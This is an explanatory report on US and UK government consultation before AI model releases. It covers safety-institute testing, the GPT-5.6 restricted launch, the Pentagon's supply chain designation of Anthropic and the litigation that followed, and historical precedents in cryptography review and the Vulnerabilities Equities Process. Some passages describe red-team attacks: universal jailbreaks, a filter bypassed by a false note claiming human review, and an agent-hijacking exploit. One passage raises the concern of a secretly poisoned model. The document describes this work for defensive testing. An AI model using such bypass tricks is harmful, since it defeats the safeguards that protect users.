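# Government consultations before AI model releases: their record and accountability

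## What pre-release consultation is and when it binds anyone

Pre-release consultation is any briefing, testing access or negotiation between an AI developer and a government about a model that is not yet generally available. The practice dates from voluntary promises that leading developers made in 2023. By May 2026 the US government had testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and the British government ran its own testing institute. Officials mostly want to learn whether a new model could help someone break into computer networks or make a chemical or biological weapon. Developers get expert testers and can say that a government has examined their product.

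Developers have nearly always taken part by choice. The distinction between voluntary and compulsory became less clear in June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review of the most capable models and, ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models already on the market. Whether a consultation changed anything, whether the government could have insisted, and whether outsiders can check are separate questions.

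### From briefing to request

A consultation usually starts with a briefing. Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in June 2026, it told the US government what it planned and what the models could do, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*.

Testers may then get the model itself, often in more than one version. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. Because a refusal reveals little about how much a model understands about pathogens, for example, developers frequently give testers models with the safeguards reduced or removed, as *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains. To test the safeguards themselves, testers need them switched on and look for a jailbreak, a technique that gets around them.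 Anthropic supplied versions ranging from unprotected to fully guarded, which let government testers develop an attack on the unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defenses. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) recommends this method to other companies.

Testers can get far more access than any customer or criminal has. For tests that began in May 2025, OpenAI gave British testers prototypes of unreleased safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for such misuse. It also turned off the system that bans abusive accounts. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the source of these details, cautions that some of the failures the testers found would be much harder to find for an attacker without such access. The number of reported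 vulnerabilities therefore doesn't show how many a criminal would have used.

Testers report their results to the developer. In the British tests, the testers met with OpenAI about once a week, filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and attacked the safeguards again after OpenAI strengthened them. Many consultations need not go further. Sometimes, as with GPT-5.6, officials also ask the developer to delay or narrow the release.

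### Which bodies can ask and which can order

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), known until June 2025 as the US AI Safety Institute, is the unit within NIST that tests models. It works by agreement with developers and cannot compel them, and NIST describes the hoped-for result as "voluntary product improvements". CAISI has no statute of its own, though a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its director resigned that July, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. By November the center still had no permanent head and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

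Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It has roughly 100 employees, some of them from the intelligence agencies, and works with those agencies on emerging threats, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It too can only ask to test models before release, and developers can refuse, as Anthropic did with a Claude model, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Britain's AI minister has defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out a law requiring testing, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

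Two American security bodies also take part. Quartz (2026) reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), a White House office for cybersecurity policy, joined the White House science office in asking OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign intelligence and protects government systems. Under the June 2026 executive order, its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold. The designation does not oblige a developer to do anything.

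The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, is the body that can issue binding orders. It does so through an "is informed" letter, which confidentially notifies one company that it now needs a license to export a particular item. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. It is less clear whether the power extends to a chatbot. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal backing for the letter to Anthropic "novel and uncertain", because someone who types a question and reads the reply never receives the model.

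### Five grades of effect

What a consultation changed can range from nothing visible to a legal order. A scale of five effect grades makes the cases comparable.

- Grade 0, nothing known. In 2024 the AI Security Institute, still under its older name, announced that it had tested a frontier model before deployment and would share more in due course. On that announcement alone nobody outside could tell whether the test altered the model.
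- Grade 1, information shared. The US and UK institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024 and published an account of what they found, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.
- Grade 2, technical fix. Government testers devised a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, against the filters around Anthropic's models. Anthropic responded by restructuring the filters, having judged that a patch for the single attack would leave the underlying weakness in place.
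- Grade 3, release delayed or narrowed. GPT-5.6 went at first to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).
- Grade 4, legal order. The example is the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic of June 12, 2026.

The grades rank how far the government's involvement reached, not how much good it did. Repairing a filter may protect more people than delaying a launch by two weeks. Grade 0 describes only the public record, so a consultation with that grade may have changed a great deal in private.

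Timing makes the higher grades harder to assign. CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user, by combining two ordinary software flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. But although CAISI had early access to the product, it ran these attacks on the released version, so the episode is not evidence that a consultation improved a product before launch. Government testers also examined Anthropic's filters before the company deployed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but Anthropic reports findings from before and after deployment without dating each one, so it is unclear which came before launch. The June 12 order also applied to models that the public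 was already using, but it belongs on the scale because it showed every other developer what the government might do.

### Effect without obligation

A consultation is binding if someone could enforce its outcome against a developer that refused. A change that the developer makes willingly, however large, is an effect of the consultation but doesn't make it binding. If Anthropic had refused to rebuild its filters, for example, CAISI and UK AISI could have complained and perhaps published their findings, but neither could have stopped the launch.

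GPT-5.6 is harder to classify. OpenAI narrowed its launch at the government's request and describes this as voluntary, in contrast to what happened to Anthropic, as Fortune (2026) noted. The executive order supports that description, because one clause rules out reading the review as a mandatory license. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. Formally, then, OpenAI could have refused.

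Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* rejects this reading. It argues that the order to Anthropic, two weeks earlier, served as an implicit threat to every later developer, so that consultation is now voluntary only in form. Under such de facto licensing, developers need government approval to release a model although no law requires it. The dates fit this argument, but the paper offers no direct evidence of OpenAI's motive. The company said that going along was the strongest path to broad availability within weeks, which it could be expected to say whether it cooperated willingly or out of fear. The request to OpenAI was not itself binding, but it came from a government that had just used a binding power on a competitor, and a developer considering refusal would have had to take that into account.

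### Six questions about accountability

Enforceability does not determine whether anyone can hold the officials to account. An agency could issue a binding order with full reasons and a right of appeal, or make an informal request that no outsider ever sees. The table applies six questions that distinguish such cases to the designation of covered frontier models, using the text of the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

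| Question | Answer under the June 2026 order |
|---|---|
| Who decides? | The NSA director, in consultation with the National Cyber Director and other officials |
| Under what published authority and standard? | The order is public; the threshold is classified |
| By what deadline? | None for the designation itself |
| With what recorded reasons? | None required; agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate" |
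| Who can review the decision? | The order names no reviewer and creates no right enforceable in court |
| What do officials report publicly? | The order requires no public report |

Under the order, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", organizations cleared to use a model ahead of its general release. This limit caps the government's early access but does not require the NSA to reach a view by any date, and the public may wait longer than 30 days for the model.

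The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects most to the NSA director both setting the standard and judging models against it, with no outside expert in a position to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, which already hold the clearances and take no money from developers, act as independent assessors, while cleared agencies still make the final decision. This would address the concern about mistakes but do less for the public, because the assessors would also work in secret.

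Agencies could have filled some of these gaps in the detailed framework that the order called for, which they finished in August 2026. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that a White House official did not immediately say what metrics the tests would use or how the government would report results. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

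### What a developer gains by saying it consulted

A company can benefit from saying that it has worked with a government. OpenAI writes that outside analysis of its systems "builds accountability and trust". Schwartz observed in *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government improve AI safety* that a government stamp of approval would help a developer's reputation, and that OpenAI would not want its competitors to get one first. The testers do not offer such a stamp. UK AISI never intended its evaluations to mark a system as "safe" or "unsafe", techUK (2024) reported. Few customers will know that, so a developer can still gain some of the reputational benefit.

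A developer gains legitimacy from a consultation whatever the testing finds, so that gain does not show that the consultation was only for show. If a company would advertise its cooperation just as readily after a test that found a dozen flaws as after one that found nothing, the advertisement is not evidence of which result occurred. The gain in legitimacy is only a reason to look for better evidence.

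Specific details would be better evidence. Anthropic, for example, admits that testers could get harmful material past an early filter by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed it. A company seeking only goodwill had no need to disclose such an embarrassing flaw, although a flaw is easier to admit once it is fixed. Independent confirmation is weaker than it appears. NIST has stated that the two companies made concrete security improvements as a result of CAISI's work, but it refers readers to the companies' blog posts for the details. AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* refers them to the same posts. The agencies knew what their testers had found and endorsed the companies' accounts, which gives those accounts some support, but readers must still rely on the developers for the details.

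### Missing results and unknown alternatives

Published fixes are not enough to calculate how often consultation changes a model. For example, if governments test 40 models and developers publish 5 fixes, each from a different test, the share of tests that led to a change could be as low as 12.5 percent (5/40), if the other 35 changed nothing, or as high as 100 percent, if all 35 led to fixes that nobody announced. Announcing more fixes would raise the lower limit, but only reports of tests that changed nothing could reduce the upper limit, and developers and agencies have little reason to publicize those.

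It is also unclear whether the unpublished cases are better or worse than the published ones. Developers like to announce a repaired flaw, which suggests that the published cases are the best ones. But developers also have trade secrets to protect, and governments have classified information, so important fixes may stay hidden. UK AISI planned to publish only select portions of its results for similar reasons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the early US agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. ABC News reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November 2026. In May 2026, NIST put CAISI's actual total at more than 40, which is similar to the invented total. But that figure counts evaluations, not models, and it was published without a breakdown of what the evaluations changed.

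A second difficulty is that even in the published cases, outsiders rarely know what the developer would have done without the consultation, so they usually can't tell whether it changed anything. A company that briefs officials in May and launches in July may have planned on July all along. Developers might also have found and fixed flaws without government help. OpenAI's biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing alongside the British tests, and some of that testing might have found the same flaws. If developers would have made all 5 fixes in the invented example anyway, the lower limit falls from 5/40 to zero.

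GPT-5.6 is a rare case in which the developer said what it would otherwise have done. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the limited preview was happening "instead of the open access launch we were planning on", in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress. But in its launch announcement, OpenAI also gave its own reason for a phased release, which was that benchmark tests cannot capture every way someone might misuse the model. Perhaps the company had intended some phasing and the government wanted more. Altman's account is more specific and probably the better guide, though a chief executive with impatient customers has some incentive to blame the government for the wait.

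## How contracts make security review enforceable for defense firms

Companies that sell to the US military accept more intrusive security review than AI developers face before a launch. Officials can enforce it because companies must agree to the rules to win a contract, and a company that then breaks them can lose its contracts or be sued for fraud. In 2026 the Pentagon used its power as a customer against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose.

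### Clearances and inspections

The National Industrial Security Program, established in January 1993, sets the rules for private companies that handle the government's classified information. Under its founding order, *Executive Order 12829* (National Archives, 1993), the National Security Council directs policy, and the Information Security Oversight Office monitors the program and issues binding directives. The detailed requirements were in a manual until February 24, 2021, when they became a federal regulation with the force of law, 32 CFR Part 117. Companies had six months to comply, as Jones explains in *NISPOM in 2026*.

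Before a company can receive classified information, the government must find it eligible, a decision usually called a facility clearance. Employees who will see the information need their own clearances. The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2024) also covers what a company must report, how it stores secrets and how it passes work to subcontractors. A separate section covers foreign ownership, control or influence, because a foreign parent could otherwise press a cleared subsidiary to hand over secrets.

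The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, grants facility clearances and checks whether cleared companies follow the regulation. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the agency granted it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

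These requirements protect the government's secrets but do little to protect the public from a company's products. An assessor who visits a cleared AI developer wants to know who has access to classified information, and has no particular reason to ask whether an upcoming chatbot could help someone make a pathogen.

### Clauses on publishing and hacking

Defense contractors also sign clauses from the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's purchasing rules. Clause 252.204-7000 is the closest to a pre-release review. It bars a contractor from giving outsiders unclassified information about the contract until the contracting officer, who manages the contract, approves in writing. The clause has exceptions, such as information that is already public.

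The contracting officer can therefore stop a publication, which nobody at CAISI can do. But the clause covers information about the contract. Suppose an AI developer trains a model with its own money, puts it on general sale and also sells it to the Army. The developer would need approval to publish a report about the Army's project, but presumably not to release the model.

Clause 252.204-7012 requires contractors to protect sensitive military information to a set standard and to report cyber incidents that affect it within 72 hours. The Pentagon has relied heavily on contractors to assess how well they meet the standard and to file the resulting score in a government database. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is meant to reduce that reliance by requiring an outside assessment for some contracts, though contractors can still assess themselves for others.

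### What a false security claim cost MORSECORP

A neglected score led to a lawsuit against MORSECORP, a software company with Army and Air Force contracts. Its head of security, Kevin Berich, sued the company and its chief executive under the False Claims Act in January 2023, according to Foley (2025). The act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over false claims for payment and keep a share of what the government recovers.

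According to Alston & Bird, the government alleged that MORSECORP's claims for payment between January 2018 and February 2023 were false or fraudulent because the company was violating security requirements in its contracts. MORSECORP settled in March 2025 for $4.6 million. The Department of Justice put Berich's share at $851,000, or 18.5 percent, leaving about $3.75 million for the government. Crowell & Moring calls this the first False Claims Act settlement based on a contractor's failure to reevaluate and promptly update its self-assessed score. Because the company settled, no court ruled on whether the allegations were true.

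The case shows how a contract can make a company's statements about security enforceable in court. A company that requests payment while breaching its security obligations may be making a false claim for public money. An AI developer that overstated its safeguards to CAISI would not be asking CAISI for money, so the False Claims Act would not apply unless the developer was also selling to the government.

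The case gives less reason for confidence that violations will be found. The disputed claims span more than five years, and the lawsuit came from an employee, Kevin Berich, who had inside knowledge and stood to collect a reward. Another firm with equally poor security but no such employee might still be submitting scores it gave itself. Outside certification should help, but only for the contracts that require it.

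### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms were looser for military users than for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits and could not see what military users typed. Both limits were already in place when the Pentagon granted the company Top Secret clearance.

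In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, held that a supplier should have no veto over military operations. In January 2026 he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

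Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the same company as either a danger to national security or essential to it. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

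The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Formal notices followed on March 4 under two laws, and the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic called this an unprecedented step against an American company, in a statement quoted in Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026).

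A supply chain risk designation ordinarily addresses the fear that a supplier will tamper with what it sells. The Pentagon made its case against Anthropic in a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Anthropic called this a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

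The claim about disabling Claude failed in the lawsuits. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the model is running on Pentagon systems, and the government did not rebut that evidence. It then shifted to a different concern, that Anthropic might deliver a new version of Claude that the company had secretly "poisoned" in training.

The Pentagon already had a safeguard against that. Each time Anthropic supplies a new Claude model for military use, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test it before the Pentagon approves it for operations. Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests. The government can enforce this pre-release review because a model that fails doesn't go onto military systems. The Pentagon never explained in its record why such tests would miss a poisoned model. If officials really believed the tests would miss one, that is a reason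 to doubt every government test of a new model, at least when the tester is looking for something the developer has hidden.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the two designations it challenged rested on laws with different rules for judicial review. One law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the defense secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive military computer systems. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges under it.

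Anthropic won the first case, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against the government on August 27. Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the definition. She found no evidence that the Pentagon had considered less intrusive measures, as the law requires, and concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for publicly criticizing it. She also struck down the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, because no law gave Hegseth the power to order it.

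The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority read the 2018 law as covering the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to deny its use. It required no bad motive, because the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior every time it trains a new version, and the military can't stay on old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the statute's other verbs, such as "sabotage", pointed to deceptive acts, and that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces limits it has disclosed.

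The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. They are much harder to reconcile on free speech. The appeals court found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for the company's views on AI safety. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive.

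The timing partly supports each side. Hegseth's ultimatum was about the contract term, and the penalties came right after Anthropic rejected it, which fits the appeals court's account. But Anthropic had kept the same two restrictions for about two years, and no one at the Pentagon had recorded a supply chain concern. In his memorandum, Michael also complained that the company had grown "increasingly hostile" through the press. On March 4, a day after the formal determination, he emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "I think we are very close here". That email is hard to explain if he thought Anthropic might sabotage its own product, and easier to explain if the designation was a bargaining tool or, as Lin concluded, a punishment.

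The email also suggests that contracts give the government less leverage when it needs the supplier. At the February meeting, Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" while saying that other vendors were available. He allowed up to six months to replace it. By April, according to news reports that Lin noted, the NSA was starting to use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. The government's threat to stop buying was less credible because it kept returning to Anthropic and had few other suppliers of comparable quality.

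For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law, and bar it from defense work, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence for a forecast.

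### What the leverage reaches

Neither designation gave the Pentagon any say over what Anthropic releases to the public. Soon after the notices went out, Mayer Brown (2026) pointed out that the supply chain clauses in defense contracts apply only to the performance of those contracts, so a contractor could keep using Claude in its other business. Hegseth had claimed a much broader reach in his February 27 announcement, but the government's lawyers did not defend that claim in court. They told Lin that contractors could use Claude for commercial work and for other federal agencies, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Under the Section 3252 designation, a contractor could even use Claude as a tool to write software for a military system.

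Anthropic's conduct that spring fits this reading. It announced Mythos on April 7, while the exclusion under the 2018 law was in force. It briefed senior officials before letting anyone outside the company use the model, though neither designation required this. The designations concerned the terms of the military's use of Claude and didn't delay or narrow a release, so the five effect grades don't apply to them.

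The indirect pressure was still considerable. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to ask how the designation affected them. The company told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and by September it said the Pentagon's label had already cost it billions in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Both figures come from Anthropic, which as a litigant had a reason to make the harm look large. Even so, a developer that depends on government revenue might well agree to delay a model if an official hinted that its contracts were at stake, even if no contract clause mentioned the release.

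Henderson also warned that, under the majority's reading, whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic did not give in on its two restrictions, so the pressure does not always work. But Anthropic had a large commercial business to fall back on. A smaller developer with most of its sales in defense would find it much harder to refuse.

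### The six questions applied to contractors

A defense contractor can get more explanation and more review than the developer of a covered frontier model. The June 2026 order doesn't require the government to give that developer reasons, and it creates no right the developer can enforce in court. But the contractor's protections don't guarantee a quick remedy. The D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case, so the exclusion had applied for more than six months by the time the judges ruled.

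| Question | Answer for defense contractors |
|---|---|
| Who decides? | The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency on facility clearances, the contracting officer on publication, and the defense secretary on supply chain exclusions |
| Under what published authority and standard? | A public regulation, public contract clauses and two public statutes, though judges disagree about how far the 2018 statute reaches |
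| By what deadline? | Contractors have 72 hours to report a cyber incident; officials took 18 months to clear Anthropic |
| With what recorded reasons? | Section 3252 requires a written finding that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available |
| Who can review the decision? | Federal courts can review supply chain exclusions; one set aside a designation of Anthropic and another upheld one |
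| What do officials report publicly? | Section 3252 requires notice to congressional committees; Anthropic saw the Pentagon's supporting documents only after it sued |

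## How the US government reviewed cryptography papers and software flaws, 1981 to 2025

In the early 1980s the NSA asked academics who worked on cryptography, the study of codes, to submit their papers for review before publication. This arrangement was looser than the security review that defense contractors accept to win contracts, and closer to today's consultations with AI developers. The government later faced the reverse problem with software, because officials often know of a dangerous flaw before the company that made the product does. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which dates from 2010, agencies decide whether to disclose such a flaw or keep it for intelligence use.

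### Cryptography papers before publication

Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, traces the arrangement to several clashes in the late 1970s. In 1977 an NSA employee, giving only his home address, wrote a letter warning that presentations at an upcoming Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers symposium on new encryption methods might violate the Arms Export Control Act. The agency's director denied trying to suppress research and pointed to a Senate committee's finding that the employee had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead, but faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing.

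In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, to keep his invention, an encryption device, secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office gave no reasons or end date and didn't say whether he could appeal. The government lifted the order that June, after protests.

In 1980 the American Council on Education formed a group to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because none of them had sought a security clearance and they could not judge how much secrecy was needed. They proposed instead that authors send a manuscript to the NSA at the same time as to a journal. The NSA would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted.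 An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody would have to submit a paper or accept a change. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he feared that a voluntary system would be a first step toward a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had seen about 46 papers and had security concerns about two of them. Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how those two cases ended, but doesn't say what changed in the papers. Dangerous papers may have been rare, or authors who expected trouble may not have submitted theirs. The NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, could escape review because the system was voluntary.

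The government could impose firmer terms on researchers it funded, as it could on defense contractors. In 1980 the NSA told the National Science Foundation, which funds academic research, that publishing the results of two proposed projects could seriously harm national security. The proposals came from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of RSA encryption. The foundation funded Adleman anyway, but his award required him to submit any results that might need classification and to delay publication for up to 60 days while officials decided. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to that language and negotiated a different version.

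The voluntary scheme had advantages that AI testing lacks. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the subject thoroughly. Even so, relations stayed tense. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Academies, 1996) lists NSA review of material for open meetings among the practices that had provoked conflict with academics. The academics had agreed to voluntary review soon after the government used a secrecy order against one of them, much as OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 soon after the order to Anthropic.

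### The 2010 policy on software flaws

A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. An agency that finds one can tell the maker, which protects everyone who installs the fix, including the foreign spies and criminals the agency wants to hack. Or it can keep the flaw secret and use it, which leaves American hospitals and banks exposed to anyone else who finds it. The government calls the different agencies' interests in this choice "equities".

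For years, the NSA decided internally whether to tell companies about flaws in their products. A retired official who handled disclosures to companies from the 1990s until 2011 told Government Technology that anyone at the agency who found a flaw in a product had to report it to a review board.

The 2010 policy was meant to bring other agencies into the decision. Its text, the US government's *Commercial and Government Information Technology and Industrial Control Product or System Vulnerabilities* (released 2015), covers flaws in commercial software and hardware, government systems and the equipment that runs critical infrastructure. It acknowledges that the government previously had "no comprehensive common policy" across its agencies.

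Agencies largely ignored the policy for several years. Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, said only the NSA was reviewing flaws between 2010 and 2013, according to Zetter's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. The NSA followed the policy internally, but the decisions did not reach the National Security Council, the White House body that was supposed to involve the other agencies.

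### Heartbleed and the lawsuit over the policy

The public learned of the process in April 2014 because of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, software that many websites use to encrypt traffic. The flaw had been in the code since 2012. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years and had exploited it. The government's denial revealed that it had a formal process for deciding whether to disclose flaws. *NSC backs disclosing software vulnerabilities* (2014) reported the National Security Council's position that officials should disclose flaws unless there was a clear national security or law enforcement need to withhold them.

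Two weeks later, Daniel (2014) wrote in *Heartbleed* that the White House had "re-invigorated" the policy that spring. He said that keeping a huge stockpile of undisclosed flaws would not serve national security, but neither would giving them up altogether, because a flaw might yield intelligence that stops a terrorist attack. He did not publish the policy.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, requested the records on May 6, 2014 and sued on July 1. The first documents arrived in December, heavily redacted, according to Mozilla's *VEP History* (2017). The government released a redacted copy of the policy in September 2015. EFF wrote that the government had blacked out every reference to "offensive" use and argued that merely admitting such use would damage national security. In January 2016, after EFF had filed a brief listing officials' own public statements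 on the subject, the government released a nearly complete version of the policy, which officials had been citing as a reason to trust them. The release came 20 months after EFF's request.

Judge Richard Seeborg read the full classified document in private and upheld the remaining redactions. In his *Order re Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2016), he found no sign of bad faith in the government's earlier, broader redactions and said that courts should not penalize an agency for reconsidering. That is fair to the officials, but they would have had little reason to reconsider without a lawsuit. EFF also found that none of the documents it had received appeared to be newer than 2010. The 2014 changes may have been changes in practice that produced no new policy document, but either way, outsiders could not check the claim that the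 White House had reinvigorated the process.

In November 2017 the Trump administration voluntarily published a new charter, the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). It makes the public's interest in cybersecurity the primary focus, whereas the 2010 policy had emphasized the government's own interests. It also calls for disclosing a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it. Civil society groups that had campaigned for reform welcomed the publication, including the Open Technology Institute (*OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter*, 2017).

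### From discovery to decision

When the NSA finds a flaw in a widely used router, it first checks whether the flaw is newly discovered and not publicly known, since only such flaws enter the review process. The NSA then recommends either disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret, and sends a description to the secretariat, which runs the process and keeps its records. Under the 2010 policy, the secretariat was the NSA directorate responsible for defending government systems. The policy required the directorate to stay neutral about the NSA's interests in any particular case.

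The secretariat must notify the other agencies by the end of Tuesday. Those agencies have five days to say whether disclosure or secrecy would affect their work, according to Zetter. The Department of Homeland Security might object that power companies rely on the router, while the CIA might want to keep reading the mail of a foreign ministry that uses it.

Technical experts from the interested agencies discuss the flaw and make a recommendation. They can consult outsiders, but only people with clearances or nondisclosure agreements. The recommendation then goes to the Equities Review Board, made up of senior officials who can commit their agencies. The board includes the NSA, the CIA, Cyber Command and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, State and Energy. Ideally the board approves the experts' recommendation. If it can't reach consensus, the majority decides.

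An agency that loses the vote can appeal. When the government released the 2010 policy in 2015, it blacked out the name of the body that hears appeals. Since 2017 the National Security Council has overseen the whole process.

The NSA has seven business days to disclose a flaw after the board decides to do so. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it must reconsider every year until it discloses the flaw or somebody else publishes or fixes it. If the government learns that a foreign adversary or criminals are exploiting the flaw, members have one business day to decide again. The board can also choose an option between disclosure and secrecy, which can mean telling only selected organizations, restricting how agencies use the flaw, or alerting the maker through "indirect means", which the policy does not explain.

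Daniel published nine questions he wanted agencies to answer before they withheld a flaw, but cautioned that there were "no hard and fast rules". Several concern the danger: how widely Americans use the product, how much harm an enemy could do with the flaw, whether someone else is likely to find it, and whether the government would notice if they did. Others concern the benefit, such as how badly the government needs the intelligence and whether it could get it another way. He also asked whether an agency could use the flaw briefly and then disclose it.

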